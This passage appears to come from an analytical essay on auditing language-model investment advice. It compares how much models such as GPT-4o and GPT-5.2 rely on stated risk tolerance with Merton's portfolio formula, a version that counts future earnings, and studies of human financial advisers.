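Ross and Lo object that stated risk tolerance is noisy. They cite research in which investors overstated their tolerance in rising markets, understated it after losses, and gave inconsistent answers when asked the same question again. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* describes a randomised trial in which reordering the response options in a questionnaire changed both a robo-adviser's risk assessments and its clients' investments.

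A language model that follows the stated answer closely will pass this noise on to the portfolio. That may explain part of the change Bakshi and colleagues measured when they switched between households' 2007 and 2009 answers. But some households may really have become more cautious during the financial crisis.

The usual correction for a noisy measurement is to pull it towards the average. If $\tau$ is the stated tolerance, $\bar{\tau}$ is the average among clients and $\rho$ is the reliability of the answer, the best linear estimate of the client's true tolerance is

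$$\hat{\tau} = \bar{\tau} + \rho\,(\tau - \bar{\tau})$$

If the stated answer has a reliability of 0.6, an adviser should respond to it only 60% as strongly. For the four clients in the first section, the gap between conservative and aggressive clients would shrink from 60 points to 36. If the age effect stayed at 10 points, FC from a forest would fall only from 0.947 to 0.867. Noise is a good reason to respond less to stated risk tolerance, but an adviser who made this correction could still have a high FC.

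### Merton's formula

The case for the defence begins with the economist Robert Merton's 1969 model of portfolio choice. An investor divides savings between equities and a riskless asset, and the best share to hold in equities is

$$w^* = \frac{\mu - r}{\gamma\sigma^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected return on equities, $r$ is the riskless rate, $\sigma$ is the volatility of equities (the standard deviation of their annual returns) and $\gamma$ is the investor's relative risk aversion. With a premium $\mu - r$ of 5%, a volatility of 18% and a $\gamma$ of 3, the share is 0.05/(3 × 0.0324), or about 51%. It is 77% with a $\gamma$ of 2, 31% with a $\gamma$ of 5 and 19% with a $\gamma$ of 8.

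The client's circumstances affect the answer only through $\gamma$. Wealth does not matter because the model assumes that rich and poor investors are equally averse to losing a given fraction of their wealth. Horizon does not matter because each year's return is independent of the last, so someone with 30 years to invest faces the same choice every year as someone with one. Differences in risk aversion therefore account for all the variation in equity shares under this classical theory, as Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017) note in *Retail Financial Advice*. An adviser who followed the formula exactly would have an FC of 1.

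Ross and Lo attribute Fieberg and colleagues' favourable view of advice based mainly on risk tolerance to portfolio theory. Merton's formula supports that view only if the client's answer is a good guide to their risk aversion, $\gamma$, and the formula's assumptions fit the client. Those assumptions don't fit most people of working age, because the formula ignores their future earnings.

### How age, income and savings enter

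Suppose a client's future earnings are certain. They then resemble a bond that pays out every year until retirement, and the client should apply Merton's share to savings and future earnings combined. As a share of savings alone, the best equity holding becomes

$$w = w^*\left(1 + \frac{H}{F}\right)$$

where $F$ is the client's savings and $H$ is the present value of the client's future earnings. For a client who can't borrow to invest, the limit is 100%.

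For example, a 60-year-old earns $60,000 a year, has $600,000 in savings, plans to retire at 65 and has a $\gamma$ of 5. At an interest rate of 2%, five years of earnings are worth about $283,000 today. The best equity share is therefore 31% × (1 + 283/600), or 45%. In the table, one fact changes at a time.

| Client | Best share in equities |
|---|---|
| As described | 45% |
| Aged 50 instead of 60 | 71% |
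| Income of $120,000 instead of $60,000 | 60% |
| Savings of $1.2 million instead of $600,000 | 38% |
| $\gamma$ of 3 instead of 5 | 76% |
| $\gamma$ of 8 instead of 5 | 28% |

Age, income and savings now all matter. In this model, extra savings lower the equity share because they make the client less dependent on safe earnings and more exposed to the stock market. This may be surprising, since suitability rules treat savings as part of a client's ability to bear losses, which would justify more equities. Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) explain in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* that a lower equity share is the standard result for a given level of long-run income. Models that distinguish necessities from luxuries can give the opposite result, because wealthier people put mainly luxuries at risk. Risky earnings also weaken the case for equities, especially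 if the client is likely to lose income when the stock market falls.

Because FC ignores the direction of an effect, a comparison with theory has to include the direction and size of each effect as well.

### What concentration a sound adviser would show

The formula with future earnings is a known rule, so the test can be tried on it. A set of 16 hypothetical clients covers every combination of a risk aversion ($\gamma$) of 3 or 8, an age of 50 or 60, an income of $60,000 or $120,000, and savings of $600,000 or $1.2 million. Risk aversion accounts for 79% of the variance that the four facts explain separately, age for 10%, and income and savings for about 5% each. FC is 0.64, and a linear surrogate would have an $R^2$ of 0.97.

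This combination of a high $R^2$ and a fairly high FC points to heuristic collapse by Ross and Lo's criteria. But the rule is optimal under its own assumptions and uses all four facts.

The result depends heavily on the clients. If they are 40 or 65 instead of 50 or 60, age accounts for 61% of the explained variance and risk aversion for 36%, because the older clients have no future earnings left. FC falls to 0.50, although the rule is the same.

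A scored questionnaire is another possible benchmark. Wealthfront, an American robo-adviser, combines a client's willingness to take risk, the consistency of their answers, and an objective measure of ability based on projected retirement income and spending, according to *How did you create the questionnaire to determine my risk score?* Suppose an invented questionnaire awards up to 30 points each for risk tolerance and time horizon and up to 20 each for income and savings, and the recommended equity share rises in proportion to the total. If clients are spread similarly across all four scales, FC is 0.29.

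| Known rule | Leading attribute and its share of variance | FC |
|---|---|---|
| Merton's formula | Risk aversion, 100% | 1.00 |
| With future earnings, clients aged 50 or 60 | Risk aversion, 79% | 0.64 |
| With future earnings, clients aged 40 or 65 | Age, 61% | 0.50 |
| Invented questionnaire | Risk tolerance and horizon, 35% each | 0.29 |

Each of these rules is defensible, so there is no single FC that a sound adviser should have. An auditor can still narrow the range by applying several rules to the same profiles the language model received. The auditor must assign a value of $\gamma$ to each risk-tolerance label, and should try several sets of values because a wider spread makes risk tolerance more important. The auditor then rounds the results to the nearest five and adds random variation to match how much the language model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. The surrogates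 are fitted in the same way for the rules and the language model, so most distortions from the importance measure will affect both FCs. A high FC counts against the language model only if it exceeds the FCs that the defensible rules produce for the same clients.

Ross and Lo's clients are between 25 and 75, so a rule that counts future earnings would probably give age a large role. GPT-4o's equity allocations depend far more on risk tolerance than on age, which makes them closer to Merton's original formula. GPT-5.4's allocations, which rely less on a single feature, are harder to judge without running the benchmark.

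Commercial robo-advisers could supply more rules to test. For *What drives robo-advice?*, Scherer and Lehner (2025) collected recommendations for 151,200 types of investor to see how far such advice follows portfolio theory. But a commercial rule is not necessarily a good standard. In a separate study of 16 German robo-advisers, Scherer and Lehner suggest that the services deliberately personalise little because familiar solutions create trust.

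### Language-model advice and a life-cycle optimum

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) compared language models' advice with a fuller version of the theory that includes uncertain earnings, unemployment, taxes and Social Security. They asked about 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send to a chatbot for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. For each year of each life, they took a message from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, replaced its figures with the simulated person's, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second language model converted the advice into dollar amounts, which determined the person's savings the next year. The benchmark was the best possible plan for people facing the same random events.

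The advice would move most respondents closer to the theory. A third of them owned no stocks, whereas more than 99% of people would own some if they followed GPT-5.2's advice. The recommended equity share averaged about 65% and declined after age 45. Choukhmane and colleagues estimated the risk aversion, $\gamma$, that would make the benchmark most closely resemble the advice. It was 5.2 for GPT-5.2 and 5.1 for Gemini 3 Flash, both within the usual range of estimates. In the simpler formula above, a $\gamma$ of 5.2 gives an equity share of only 30% without future earnings, and 65% when future earnings are worth about 1.2 times savings.

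The match was worse for people under 45. The benchmark puts very high shares in equities early in life, while GPT-5.2 tended to recommend building an emergency fund first. GPT-5.2 also relied on simple rules for saving, and about 30% of the saving rates it recommended were multiples of 10%. A prompt that stated all the person's circumstances and the economic assumptions reduced that to about 15%, but did not improve rebalancing. When stock prices moved, people who followed the advice let their equity share drift with the market, whereas the benchmark restores the target share. Choukhmane and colleagues think this is because the advice mostly concerns new savings.

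The decline with age shows that the advice did not depend on risk tolerance alone. However, only 43% of respondents mentioned their attitude to risk in any message, while every profile in Ross and Lo's study states it. A language model may use age more when the user has not stated a risk preference, as the questionnaire study by Cho and colleagues also suggested. The comparison also could not test whether GPT-5.2 responds too strongly to stated risk tolerance, because the benchmark gives everyone the same $\gamma$.

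### What human advisers do

Foerster and colleagues studied the portfolios of about 800,000 clients of more than 10,000 Canadian advisers. The clients' attributes, including risk tolerance, age, horizon, income and financial knowledge, together explained only 12% of the variation in equity shares. The adviser's identity alone explained 22%, and the attributes and adviser together explained 30%. An adviser's own portfolio strongly predicted the clients' portfolios.

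Foerster and colleagues tested whether the pattern arises only because clients choose advisers who think as they do. They examined clients who had to change advisers because theirs had died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved towards those of the new adviser's other clients, so advisers were responsible for at least part of the pattern.

Risk tolerance stood out among the client attributes. In the working-paper version, *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014), clients with high risk tolerance held nearly 40 percentage points more in equities than otherwise similar clients with very low tolerance. A long horizon added about 6 points compared with a short one, and income made almost no difference. This ranking resembles GPT-4o's. But a surrogate that explained 12% of the variation would not meet the high fidelity that Ross and Lo require, so they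 could not diagnose heuristic collapse in these advisers, even though two similar clients might receive very different portfolios. The figures also describe clients' holdings, which reflect their own decisions as well as the advice.

Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, had 190 private-bank advisers choose one of seven portfolios for each of ten invented clients. The chosen portfolio's risk correlated at 0.40 with the adviser's own rating of the client's risk tolerance and at −0.41 with the client's age. Ten clients are too few to separate the effect of age from that of the other facts in the descriptions. When the prompts contained no details about an adviser, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite chose safer portfolios for the same clients, averaging 3.50 and 2.53 on the seven-point scale, compared with 3.68 for the advisers. These averages don't show which facts the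 models used.

Rumpf and colleagues ran the human study closest to Ross and Lo's audit. In April 2015, 421 independent German advisers each saw five invented clients described by up to 14 facts, and said how much each client should put into risky assets for retirement. The researchers chose profiles that made the effects of the facts easier to separate. On average, the advisers recommended 29 percentage points less in risky assets for clients over 65 than for those under 35. Going from the lowest to the highest stated risk tolerance added about 21 points, and doubling the client's income added about 3.5.

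If the clients' ages were spread evenly, age accounted for about twice as much variance in these recommendations as stated risk tolerance did. FC for those two attributes alone would be about 0.56, and counting income and experience would lower it. These recommendations are better evidence against GPT-4o than the suitability rules are, because they show professionals giving age far more weight when they also know the client's risk tolerance. They don't show that the professionals' advice was correct. Individual recommendations still varied around the fitted values with a standard deviation of about 28 points, even after Rumpf and colleagues accounted for client and adviser characteristics. The advisers also seemed to overlook the amount to be invested, which 64% of them marked as applicable to their decision but which had no measurable effect on what they recommended.
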